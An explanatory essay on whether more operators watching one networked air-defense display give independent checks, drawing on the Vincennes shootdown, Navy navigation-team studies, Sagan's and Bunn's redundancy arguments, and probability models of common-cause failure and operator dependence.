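# Do More Operators on One Shared Display Mean More Independent Checks?

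## The shared display, its watchers and what an independent check is

A shared display is a networked picture of the aircraft and ships in an area, which several operators see from the same data. Warships, ground-based missile batteries and radar aircraft have such displays. Each symbol on the screen stands for a track, the system's running record of one detected object. A track includes the object's position, course, speed, height and an identity label such as "friend" or "hostile". Operators watch the tracks, report on them by voice and advise whoever has the authority to fire.

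Several people may be assigned to the same display because there is too much work for one person. They may also be there for human redundancy, which means giving two or more people the same monitoring or checking task so that one can catch what another misses. Whether an extra watcher can catch what the others miss depends a good deal on where the displayed information comes from.

### From a radar echo to a labeled track

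A radar repeatedly measures an object's range, bearing and elevation. A computer joins these measurements into a track and gives it a number. For *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (2004), Calfee and Rowe interviewed five specialists, then built a software model of the air-defense team on a cruiser with Aegis, a U.S. Navy radar and missile system. In their model, an air contact has a track number, point of origin, course, speed, altitude, apparent size on radar, any electronic signals it emits, and its response to Identification Friend or Foe.

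In Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the ship's equipment transmits a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply, which appears beside the radar return. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder, according to a sheet on air warfare in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*. A reply can also mislead. After the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) recorded that Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode, including the one the airliner was using.

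*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how a track gets its identity label in Aegis and in Patriot, the U.S. Army's ground-based missile system. In both, an operator can assign the label by hand from the track's location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions, or the system can assign it automatically from preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. Some rules depend very little on the aircraft itself. In July 1988, American ships in the Persian Gulf had orders to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A symbol on the screen therefore combines a measured position with a label that is inferred or sometimes set by a standing order. In endorsing the 1988 investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter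 for human judgment.

Ships and aircraft then share information about contacts over two data links, Link 11 and Link 16, which creates what the military calls a common picture. The Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that the Navy developed in the 1990s, shares the raw measurements. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, still describes it as a live data-sharing system. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the process. A processor on each ship receives the measurements from every radar and IFF set on the network and converts the remote ones into its own coordinates. It weights each measurement by the sensor's accuracy and combines them all into a composite track, which has the same number on every unit. An operator on one designated ship can enter the identity rules, and the network applies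 them on all the others. According to the U.S. Navy, every unit runs identical algorithms and therefore has the same display of air tracks.

Sharing measurements improves tracking, because when one ship's radar loses an aircraft for a while, measurements from the others maintain the track. But when two ships' screens agree about a label, their agreement is little evidence that the label is correct, because identical software working on the same data could hardly produce different labels. The network's engineers met a related problem with radar clutter, which generates false tracks. A rate of false tracks that one ship could tolerate was often too high for a whole network, so they added processing to keep the rate down. At most stations, operators can check the basis for a symbol by calling up a display that shows which sensors contribute to the track, the track's history and the rules in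 force.

### The people at the consoles

On a warship, the shared display is in the combat information center, where operators watch the displays, report by voice and advise the commanding officer. A sheet in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* lists the center's tasks as collecting, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. Calfee and Rowe count eleven people on the air-defense team of a cruiser that coordinates air defense for a carrier and its escorts.

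When an unknown aircraft appears, the radar controller runs the radar that detects it. The identification operator (the "identification supervisor" on that cruiser) sends the IFF challenge and, when ordered, starts the radio queries and warnings. An electronic warfare operator checks a separate receiver for signals from the aircraft's own radar, which can reveal its type. The air-warfare coordinator, whose full Navy title is anti-air warfare coordinator, manages the identification as a whole. That title was still in use when Husted photographed an officer at the post for *USS Mahan (DDG 72) Sailors Stand Combat Information Center Watch* (2025). The tactical action officer, who represents the captain in defending the ship, evaluates the result and usually has authority to release weapons. The commanding officer, when present, can make the decision personally.

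Nearly all the watchers wear headsets. One officer, in TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, described people with a different voice circuit in each ear. A spoken report therefore reaches much of the room at once, and a watcher may well hear an answer before looking at the screen.

The eleven people in the room provide fewer than eleven checks on a label because most of them have other jobs, such as operating the data links, firing the missiles on command or repairing the equipment. Kahn and colleagues write that "several" qualified sailors help identify a track in an Aegis engagement, and that they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Some of those sailors also have information that the others lack, such as the data from the electronic warfare operator's receiver.

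### Trusting the aid too much

Automation bias is the use of an automated aid's output instead of one's own search for information. It can lead an operator to overlook something (an omission error) or to do something wrong (a commission error).

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. The computers on the *Vincennes* were set to raise an alert for inbound aircraft at ranges of 45 to 55 miles and again at 15 to 30 miles. A hypothetical watcher who relied on those alerts for detection would do nothing about an aircraft that first appeared at 40 miles until it came within 30 miles.

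A commission error happens when an operator follows an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. But if no information available to the operator contradicted the aid, it is hard to call following it a bias, or to say what a more skeptical colleague in the next seat would have found.

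### What makes a check independent

Say that a watcher misses one wrong label in ten (the figure is only for illustration), and that a second watcher, just as good, joins the first. The tempting calculation is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, and a third watcher would bring it down to 1/1,000. This is the product rule, and it rests on a condition. The formula that always holds is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

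The second watcher's ordinary miss rate can replace the last term only if the second watcher is an independent check. A check is independent if its chance of missing an error is the same whether or not the other checks missed it.

Suppose two watchers each catch nine errors in ten when tested alone. Out of 1,000 wrong labels, the first watcher misses 100, so the second can only help by catching some of those. If those 100 are no harder for the second watcher than the other 900, ten get through, which is the one in a hundred expected from independent checks. If they are exactly the labels that the second watcher also misses, all 100 get through and the second watcher adds nothing. Real pairs can fall anywhere between these two cases, and individual scores don't show where, so someone has to count the errors that both watchers miss.

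### One airliner and three kinds of mistake

An airliner takes off from an airport where fighters are also based and climbs toward a cruiser. Someone on the cruiser misidentifies it as a fighter on an attack run. How much a second watcher can do about the mistake depends on what caused it.

A reading error occurs when an operator misreads or misreports a correct picture. For example, the display may show a civil IFF code and a rising altitude, but the identification operator glances at the wrong line and announces a descending fighter. Every other console in the room shows the correct data, so a second watcher who looks up the altitude has a fresh chance to get it right. The two readings may be close to independent, since nothing in the picture makes both people likely to make the same mistake. But a watcher who takes the altitude from the headset is relying on the first reading. On the *Vincennes*,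 the recorded data showed a climbing airliner, but three other watchstanders supported an operator's report that it was descending. The U.S. Department of Defense review found it "not clear" that they had reached that belief independently.

The picture becomes wrong if the operator's IFF set is still listening at the range of the airport, a fighter on the runway there replies with a military code, and the operator enters "fighter" as the airliner's identity. (The 1988 investigation considered a stray reply of this sort possible.) One person's slip then appears on every console in the network, and even a colleague who reads the label carefully will get the wrong identity. This is a checkable picture error, meaning that other information within the operators' reach shows that the picture is wrong. In this case, the aircraft is climbing, the electronic warfare receiver picks up a commercial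 aircraft's radar, and the flight is in the airline's timetable. An added watcher helps by checking one of these sources, since someone who reads only the label will repeat the error.

Operators can miss information that is available to them. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor on the *Vincennes* checked the published flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the plane was late. When the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024, Navy investigators judged the decision wrong given "the totality of information available" to the ship's captain, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

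Suppose the same airliner's transponder has failed, its radar is off, it is a charter flight in no timetable, and its crew isn't listening on the frequency the cruiser uses for warnings. A standing rule labels it hostile because of where it took off. The picture is wrong and nothing the operators can see contradicts it, which makes this an uncheckable picture error. Ten people looking at that screen are no more able than one to discover that the contact is an airliner. The most an extra person can do is notice how little supports the label and press for new information. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, recommends something like this when no IFF reply comes back, telling the crew to get as many air units as possible onto the contact. It adds that if time is short and the correct reply still hasn't come, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy.

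Whether operators can check an error independently depends on how much time they have. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that Patriot operators in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Their screens sometimes showed false targets caused by other Patriot batteries nearby, and 15 seconds was too little time to sort those out and also use some other means to determine whether a target was friend or foe. A crew with five minutes can consult a timetable, but a crew with 15 seconds effectively cannot, even if the error looks checkable in a later inquiry.

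A mixture of these mistakes can make the product rule fail even when the two watchers are careful and never talk to each other. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 wrong labels are uncheckable, so both watchers miss them, and each watcher also misses 50 of the other 950. Each still misses one in ten overall. Even if their misses among the 950 are fully independent, about three of those labels get past both watchers. With the 50 uncheckable ones, the total is about 53, while multiplying the two overall miss rates predicts ten.

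There are three views of what an extra operator adds. The first is that each added watcher is an added check, because each might notice what the others have missed. The second is that people watching one display fail together, because they depend on the same data and labels, and often on the same spoken reports. The third is that an extra operator's value depends on how the crew is arranged: who looks at what, in what order, and whether they already know what a colleague has concluded.

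## The case that added watchers are added checks

The first view starts from the fact that only one person has to catch a mistake. If five people hear a wrong report and each would notice only half of such reports, all five miss it about one time in 32, provided their misses are independent. The extra listeners may not require extra staff, since most of them are in the room to do some other job. The best evidence for this view comes from researchers who went to sea with the U.S. Navy and found young, often inexperienced crews doing difficult work reliably.

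### Many listeners on an aircraft carrier

By the mid-1980s, most studies of organizations that do hazardous work under severe time pressure had concluded that they would fail spectacularly sooner or later. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, looked at three apparent exceptions: Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on U.S. Navy aircraft carriers. A high-reliability organization is, roughly, one that does such work every day and almost never has the failure it can't afford. (The definition is still unclear, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026).)

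Carriers were the strangest of the three because their crews should have made beginners' mistakes all the time. Power companies and air traffic control rely on long training, careful selection and stable teams. A carrier had a young crew, about half of its officers left each year, and nearly everyone aboard had changed after about forty months.

Rochlin and colleagues offered redundancy as part of the explanation, and they were most interested in redundancy around decisions. Almost everyone who helps land an aircraft takes part in a constant loop of talk and verification, on several channels at once and with many people listening. They write that the purpose is for somebody to notice anything out of place before it causes trouble. For example, the crew has to set the arresting cables for the weight of the incoming plane. If someone calls out the wrong type of plane, any listener who can see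 the plane can object while it is still in the air.

The Combat Direction Center, a carrier's version of the combat information center, worked similarly. Fairly junior officers made crucial decisions there, but senior people oversaw them even in calm periods. Several others were "just watching", either keeping track of each other's jobs or following events from elsewhere.

A listener who notices something must also be able to act on it. On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranked sailor had a duty to stop flight operations when the situation called for it, without asking anyone first. Superiors might review the decision afterward, but they didn't punish a sailor for a wrong decision and often praised a right one in public.

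Some of what Rochlin and colleagues count as redundancy is backup, not checking. The ship runs some units below capacity so that they can take over another unit's work, and it has people who can step into jobs other than their own. This helps if a console fails or an operator collapses, but not if an operator is working normally and is wrong.

It is hard to say how much of the carriers' success came from the listeners. Rochlin and colleagues spent considerable time on several ships, but they called their exposure limited and their comparisons with other organizations far from complete. They also credited continual training, robust procedures, and the long-serving chief petty officers who circulate among similar ships. One of their observations suggests that having many listeners isn't enough to keep risks low. When one carrier had two weeks less than usual to prepare for deployment, the risks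 to people and equipment were visibly higher, though the ship presumably had as many listeners as any other.

Another reason for caution is that flight operations are only one part of a carrier's work and may not be typical of the rest, as *Organizing for Reliability* notes. The same book retells a story about a gun drill with a step nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognized that the man was holding the horses. Some posts on a modern ship may also survive out of habit, so a watcher's presence is weak evidence that the watcher catches anything. The political scientist Scott Sagan went further, arguing that redundancy can itself make a system less safe.

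### Fixing a ship's position

The carrier research doesn't look closely at particular errors and the people who caught them. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error* (1988), came closer by studying navigation teams on several large Navy ships. One person can usually navigate a ship in open water, but near a harbor the work requires a team of up to ten. The team draws the ship's position on a chart, so its product is also a picture, and an observer can trace how a mistake gets into that picture and how it is removed.

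The basic job is the position fix, which the team usually repeats every three minutes. Two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with a telescopic sight and a compass scale. At a signal, together they sight three landmarks, such as a lighthouse or a water tower, and read the direction to each as three digits, so 128 means 128 degrees clockwise from north. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets a protractor to each angle and draws a line through that landmark's position on the chart, and the ship must be somewhere on that line.

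Two lines give a position, but almost any two lines cross somewhere, even if one of them comes from a wrong number. So the team always uses three. Because no reading is perfect, the three lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger.

How much larger depends on the mistake. If a landmark is two nautical miles away, a bearing that is off by one degree moves the line about 70 yards from the ship's true position, which might pass for ordinary scatter. A bearing taker who swaps two digits and reports 182 instead of 128 is off by 54 degrees, and that line misses the ship by more than a mile and a half. The plotter doesn't have to be suspicious to see that something is wrong. (The triangle doesn't show which bearing is the bad one.)

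The method can also expose some faults that affect every reading. If the compass behind both sights is off by ten degrees, all three lines turn by that angle, each around its own landmark. They then no longer meet near one point, unless the ship and the three landmarks happen to lie on a single circle. The plotter can compare the readings with the landmarks' charted positions, which don't depend on the instruments.

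### Errors that the conning officer never saw

Seifert and Hutchins observed real operations, not simulations. They took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two ships, and recorded sound and video on another. Hutchins had many years of experience as an ocean navigator, which presumably helped him recognize slips that went by quickly.

The observers found "surprisingly high rates of error", but the teams themselves detected and corrected "virtually all" of the errors. All the teams did their job satisfactorily, and anyone who saw only the finished positions sent to the conning officer, who directs the ship's movements, would not have suspected many mistakes.

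This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the first view, but the paper gives no count of the errors, no breakdown by type and no tally of who caught them. A reader can't turn "virtually all" into a miss rate, or work out whether two members tended to miss the same errors. Observers may also overlook errors that nobody corrected, since an error is easiest to notice when somebody corrects it out loud. Recordings and an expert observer reduce this risk but don't remove it.

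According to the paper, the plotter caught many of the wrong bearings when drawing the lines, and members who were simply keeping an eye on the people around them caught many other errors.

In one case, a ship was directly west of a harbor entrance at noon, and somebody asked a novice navigator how far west it should go if it was to be back by 16:00. The novice measured the distance the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbor, ending at a point far to the west. A more experienced quartermaster, an enlisted navigation specialist, was watching and objected that the ship couldn't keep going west all the way to that point.

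To see the mistake, suppose the ship was already one hour from the harbor. It needed one of its four hours to get home from there, and it could split the other three evenly between going farther out and coming back. It should turn around at 13:30. The novice's mark was four hours from the harbor, so a ship that went there would arrive at 15:00 and get home at 19:00.

We may learn more about a shared display from this case than from the misread bearings. The quartermaster had no second instrument. Two people looked at the same chart, which was correct, and one saw that the other was using it wrongly.

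### Why colleagues noticed

According to Seifert and Hutchins, catching an error requires access to it, enough knowledge to expect something different, attention, and a perspective from which it is visible.

Members had access to each other's work because they worked within sight or earshot of one another. A member's "horizon of observation" is the part of the work that the member can see or hear. The more of the job that falls inside other people's horizons, the more likely someone is to catch a mistake. In a 1989 conference version of the paper, Seifert and Hutchins list this mutual monitoring among the features that helped remove errors. They also noticed that members seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work to which they could contribute, which shouldn't be assumed of every crew.

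Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to more complex work such as plotting, so people advance in the same direction as the information. Whoever receives a number has therefore probably had the job of producing such numbers, and knows how they go wrong. The team's work areas are also close together, which lets senior members oversee the others' work and take it over if necessary, according to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's research. Seifert and Hutchins point out that none of this is necessary. The match between career path and data path was apparently a very useful accident.

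Perspective is the least obvious of the four. A bearing taker can read 128 as three digits on a scale without thinking of it as a direction. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, so a number that looked fine on the scale may look absurd on the chart. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often acted as "meter readers" and passed on mistakes they could have recognized.

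A display that showed the whole compass circle might help by reminding bearing takers where they were pointing. But Seifert and Hutchins warned that someone who knows which reading would be plausible may start to see that reading. The bearing taker would make fewer wild errors but might become less able to report a reading that was surprising but correct.

When the workload is heavy, operators make more mistakes and have less attention left to catch each other's. Two watchers may each be reliable on average, but if the same few minutes overload them, they will both miss an error more often than the product rule predicts.

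Some ships had a qualified navigator act as an evaluator, who did none of the calculations but watched how the others did them and checked whether the result matched the world outside. However, the evaluator may detect an error later than someone involved in the calculation would. The team also has one fewer capable person to do the work, so the others may make more mistakes.

### The team as a single system

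Hutchins began this fieldwork in earnest in 1984, as a civilian scientist at a Navy research center. His resulting theory, in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), treats the whole navigation team and its tools as one system that computes the ship's position. The general idea, known as distributed cognition, is that thinking can be spread over several people and the things they use. The group may then have abilities or weaknesses that nobody could predict from its members individually.

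When a ship's crew takes a fix, for example, a direction outside the ship becomes a number on a scale, then a spoken report, an entry in a log, and finally a pencil line. Nobody does the whole calculation. People at later steps can catch a mistake made earlier because they handle the information in a different form and for a different purpose.

On this account, the team's reliability comes from its organization, so the theory gives only qualified support to the claim that each added watcher is an added check. Hutchins says that two or more heads are not always better than one, and in a computer simulation of communicating groups, more communication wasn't always better either. These teams didn't become good at removing errors by adding people who repeated someone else's job in the same form and from the same source.

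### From the chart to the shared display

The navigation result may not apply to a room full of people at one display, because the navigation team could compare a wrong value with several others from different sources. The bearing takers used separate sights on opposite sides of the ship and took bearings from different landmarks. The team might have depth or radar readings as well. A mariner who saw the work done on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 describes another source in a gCaptain forum thread, *The Technology of Team Navigation*. While the bridge team took its visual bearings, a second team in the combat information center plotted the position by radar, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility suddenly dropped.

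On a shared display, software resolves much of that disagreement before anyone looks. The Cooperative Engagement Capability does the plotter's work, and an operator who looks only at the resulting symbol doesn't see how well the radars' measurements agreed. Operators at most stations can call up the sensors behind a track, but they have to think of doing it. A wrong identity label is harder to notice than a wrong position, because mislabeling a track "hostile" doesn't make the radars' measurements disagree.

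The objection is much weaker for reading errors, since a colleague can catch a wrong report by looking at the screen. The quartermaster did something similar with the novice's mark on the chart. Each added watcher can be an added check for these errors, although the four conditions still apply. For instance, a busy watcher may never look at the screen.

The knowledge condition may also be harder to meet. In the navigation teams, the person who received a number had usually once done the job of producing it. Rochlin and colleagues observed that the Navy trains its officers as generalists, so many are new to their posts and must learn the details from senior enlisted specialists. An officer who has never worked an identification console may be slower to see how its operator could have made a mistake.

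The flight-deck rule that anyone may call a halt, and that nobody suffers for being wrong, would also be harder to keep in an air-defense room. A sailor who stops flight operations for no good reason delays the ship, and the safe choice is usually clear. An air-defense crew may have no safe choice, since holding fire could be fatal if the aircraft really is attacking.

For errors in the shared picture that can be checked, the navigation result applies only where someone uses a source other than the wrong label. The electronic warfare operator has a separate receiver and so is roughly like a second bearing taker, but someone still has to act as the plotter and compare that operator's data with the label.

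None of the navigation teams' success at removing mistakes applies to errors in the shared picture that operators can't check. The teams removed mistakes because a wrong number eventually conflicted with a landmark, another reading or what someone knew, and operators have none of these to compare with an uncheckable error.

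## The case that watchers of one display fail together

Watchers of a shared display mostly lack the navigation teams' separate instruments, so a fault in the picture affects them all. Each also knows that others are watching, which may change how carefully they look. The best-known statement of both concerns is in a paper about guards at nuclear sites.

### Why more guards might mean less security

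After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the U.S. Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants and weapons facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, through common-mode error, social shirking or overcompensation.

A common-mode error, or common-cause failure, is one fault that defeats several components or checks at once. Sagan illustrated it with airliner engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too.

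Suppose each engine fails on one flight in a hundred (an invented figure, far too high for a modern jet) and the plane can fly on any one engine. A plane with one engine loses all power on 1% of flights, a plane with two on about 0.8%, and a plane with three on about 1.2%. The third engine helps only when the first two both fail without a fire, which almost never happens, while the risk of fire grows with every engine. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis to conclude that two engines would be safer than three or more on the 777.

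An added watcher resembles the third engine only if that person can introduce errors into the shared display. Anyone authorized to assign identity labels can put a wrong one on every console in the network, so each additional person with that authority is another source of shared error. A watcher who can only look and speak brings less of this risk, though a false report over the headsets might have a similar effect.

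Social shirking means doing a job less reliably because you believe others will do what you don't. Sagan thought engineers had neglected it because the spare parts in a machine, unlike people in an organization, are not aware that they have backups.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, restates his calculation of how far this could go. The calculation assumes that a guard working alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each is 60% effective and the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair is 84% effective, better than one guard. Three guards, at 45% each, do slightly worse than two. Five guards, at 15% each, are only 56% effective as a group, which is worse than a single guard, and six are completely ineffective.

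The guards in this calculation still fail independently, and all the harm comes from individuals making less effort. So shirking could make a large crew unreliable even if everyone had a separate source of information, and a common-cause failure could defeat a crew that never shirked. People watching one display may have both problems.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, offers a possible example of shirking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed. That may be right, but a hundred conscientious reviewers could also miss an error if they all relied on the same documents, and we can't tell which happened from the number of people who missed it.

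Overcompensation happens when people take larger risks because they trust a backup. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. A joint in the booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, supported a postponement until a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both rings, so the second failed for the same reason as the first.

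Other accounts of the accident put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's gradual acceptance of abnormal results, and we can't tell from the managers' recollections how much the second ring mattered. Still, something similar could happen in air defense. A captain might fire sooner on a "hostile" label because ten people have seen it and nobody has objected, which would be a mistake if those ten people had only the label to go on. Such carelessness need not be irrational. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that rational calculation can lead people to take too little care, and that safety backups are one of the causes.

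### Does the effort really collapse?

Bunn agreed with Sagan that guards aren't like spare parts and added reasons why a larger force may be less effective per person. A site in a hurry may make its existing guards work longer hours, or hire people with less training and weaker background checks. But he didn't accept that effectiveness falls to zero at six guards. Many sites around the world have large guard forces, so people experienced in protecting them evidently don't believe it either.

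He changed one assumption, multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points for every new guard. The table shows both versions for the first six guards.

| Guards | Each guard (Sagan) | Whole force (Sagan) | Each guard (Bunn) | Whole force (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
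| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same result for a pair of guards but lead to opposite advice for larger forces. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force's effectiveness quickly approaches 100% and stays near it as many more are added. Bunn also drew a curve that shows guards becoming more effective as their numbers grow, at least at first. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them.

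No public data showed which curve was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already held, with weapons like those in laser tag. He warned that guards know when a test is under way, so the test may hide the shirking that researchers want to measure. The same problem affects any experiment in which a crew knows that someone is scoring its vigilance.

Some of Bunn's other objections also apply to watchers. He pointed out that extra guards who add little against three attackers may be essential against ten. Roughly the same is true of a crew when the sky is too crowded for one person to look at every track. Having more people also makes it possible to require two for a dangerous action, as nuclear-weapons sites routinely do.

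In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three hypotheses in a computer simulation. An earlier conference version models a site that needs ten guards and starts with eight. After a delay, managers notice the security gap and hire guards in proportion to it. With no complications, security rises to the desired level.

Adding guards at the simulated site backfired because of a common-mode error, infiltration, in which some guards secretly work for the attackers. Infiltration becomes more likely when the force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it. Security improved at first, then fell before it reached the target. The managers responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators. When Ghaffarzadegan let the capacity for supervision grow with the force, security reached the target. An air-defense crew seldom includes enemy agents, but it may have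 operators who can change labels and nobody with time to supervise them.

Shirking alone didn't make adding guards backfire in the long run, but it wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness fell to 70% with 1.2 times as many guards as necessary, to 60% with 1.5 times as many, and to 55% with at least twice as many. On those figures, it takes about 17 guards to do the work of ten. Overcompensation alone also didn't cause a backfire, but it led managers to open more risky facilities until the site was vulnerable to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan therefore counted two of Sagan's hypotheses, common-mode error and shirking, as supported.

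The result for shirking follows largely from the 55% floor. Ghaffarzadegan reports that other curves give the same overall pattern as long as effectiveness doesn't approach zero, but Sagan's straight line does reach zero. Ghaffarzadegan and Sagan therefore differ on how much effort people really withdraw. Neither calculation can settle that question, which needs experiments.

Ghaffarzadegan summarizes two more replies that question what an added person contributes. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards are redundant in the engineering sense, because one guard can't necessarily perform the whole function. By that reasoning, someone in a combat information center who hears an identification report but isn't trained to judge it isn't a backup for the identification operator. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, held that the most important effect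 of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. If so, the people in charge may be relying on a check that nobody is making.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Common-cause failure is a stronger objection to the first view than shirking is, because it doesn't require anyone to be lazy. Suppose an error has reached the crew. Let c be the chance that it is an error no watcher can see, and let p be each watcher's chance of missing it if it is any other error. If the watchers are otherwise independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is

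P(all n miss) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

The number of watchers appears only in the second term. With the invented figures c = 0.05 and p = 0.2, one watcher misses the error with probability 0.24, two both miss it with probability 0.088, and three all miss it with probability 0.058. A fourth watcher lowers the probability to 0.052, and no number of watchers can lower it below 0.05.

Testing a single watcher would show only the 0.24 miss rate. From that, the product rule would predict miss rates of 0.24² = 0.058 for two watchers and 0.24³ = 0.014 for three. On these figures, three watchers together miss about as many errors as the rule predicts for two, which is about four times as many as it predicts for three.

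The formula also helps in choosing between adding a watcher and improving the picture. For a crew of three, a fourth watcher reduces the miss rate from 0.058 to 0.052, while halving c, perhaps by getting identity information from an additional source, would reduce it to 0.033. For a single watcher, adding a second helps more, reducing the rate from 0.24 to 0.088, while halving c reduces it only to 0.22. The second view is therefore weakest as an objection to the first extra watcher and becomes stronger with each one after that.

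The size of c depends on people as well as equipment. c always includes uncheckable picture errors, and it includes checkable ones too if every watcher reads the label and nobody consults the other information. Suppose 5% of the errors are uncheckable and the crew could discover another 15% only by consulting the electronic warfare receiver or a flight schedule. If nobody does so, c is 0.20 and three watchers together miss about 21% of the errors. If all three consult those sources, and catch these errors as reliably as others, the share they miss returns to about 6%.

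If each watcher reads the screen directly instead of relying on one spoken report, c is zero for reading errors and the formula reduces to the product rule.

### How many independent watchers is a crew worth?

Some errors are harder to see than others, so dividing them into those nobody can see and those everyone is equally likely to see is a simplification. An airliner that strays from its usual route and doesn't answer radio calls would look suspicious to most watchers, but one of them might recognize it as an airliner.

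Research on group signal detection, which studies how well groups pick out a faint signal among noise, provides a formula for this kind of partial overlap. The psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues worked out how well a group can do if it combines its members' judgments in the best possible way. If n judges are equally good and the errors of any two of them have a correlation r, the group is worth

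n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all of them always err in the same direction by the same amount.

The formula comes from averaging. Suppose each watcher rates how threatening a track looks, and each rating is the true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent, high and low errors tend to cancel, and the variance of the average (a measure of its scatter) is one watcher's variance divided by n. If the errors are correlated, the watchers share part of each error, and averaging can't cancel that part. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the effective number of judges is smaller by the same factor.

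If all eleven people on the air-defense team that Calfee and Rowe described judged the same track, they would count as 5.5 independent judges with r = 0.1, about three with r = 0.25, and fewer than two with r = 0.5. The effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/r, however many people join, so a crew with r = 0.5 can never count as more than two.

Even those figures may overstate the benefit, because a group's sensitivity (its ability to tell a signal from noise) grows only with the square root of the effective number of judges. Eleven independent judges are about 3.3 times as sensitive as one, but eleven judges with r = 0.5 are only about 1.35 times as sensitive.

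The formula applies to a group that pools graded opinions, while the shared-fault formula applies to a crew that acts on a single objection. Acting on any objection catches the most errors, but watchers also object to correct labels. If each of eleven independent watchers wrongly objects to 5% of correct labels, at least one of them will object to about 43% of correct labels. The crew of a ship that may be under attack can't treat every objection as decisive, so somebody has to weigh the opinions, and then the correlation between them matters.

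In a real crew, errors will be more correlated between some pairs of operators than others. The electronic warfare operator has a separate receiver, so their errors are probably less like everyone else's. Adding that operator to ten people with similar information may improve the group's judgment more than adding an eleventh person like them.

### Dependence in five steps

When nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident, they have to include the chance that an operator makes an error and the person who should catch it also fails. They usually start with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). A 1980 draft of its manual, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, has a section on the level of dependence between two operators assigned to the same reactor panels, a situation close to that of two people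 at one display.

Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes another checker's miss more likely. THERP divides it into five levels, from zero to complete. In the equations, k is the second checker's miss rate when it doesn't depend on the first checker's. The table applies the equations to two checkers who would each miss one error in ten when working alone.

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate once the first has missed | For k = 0.1 | Chance that both miss |
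|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

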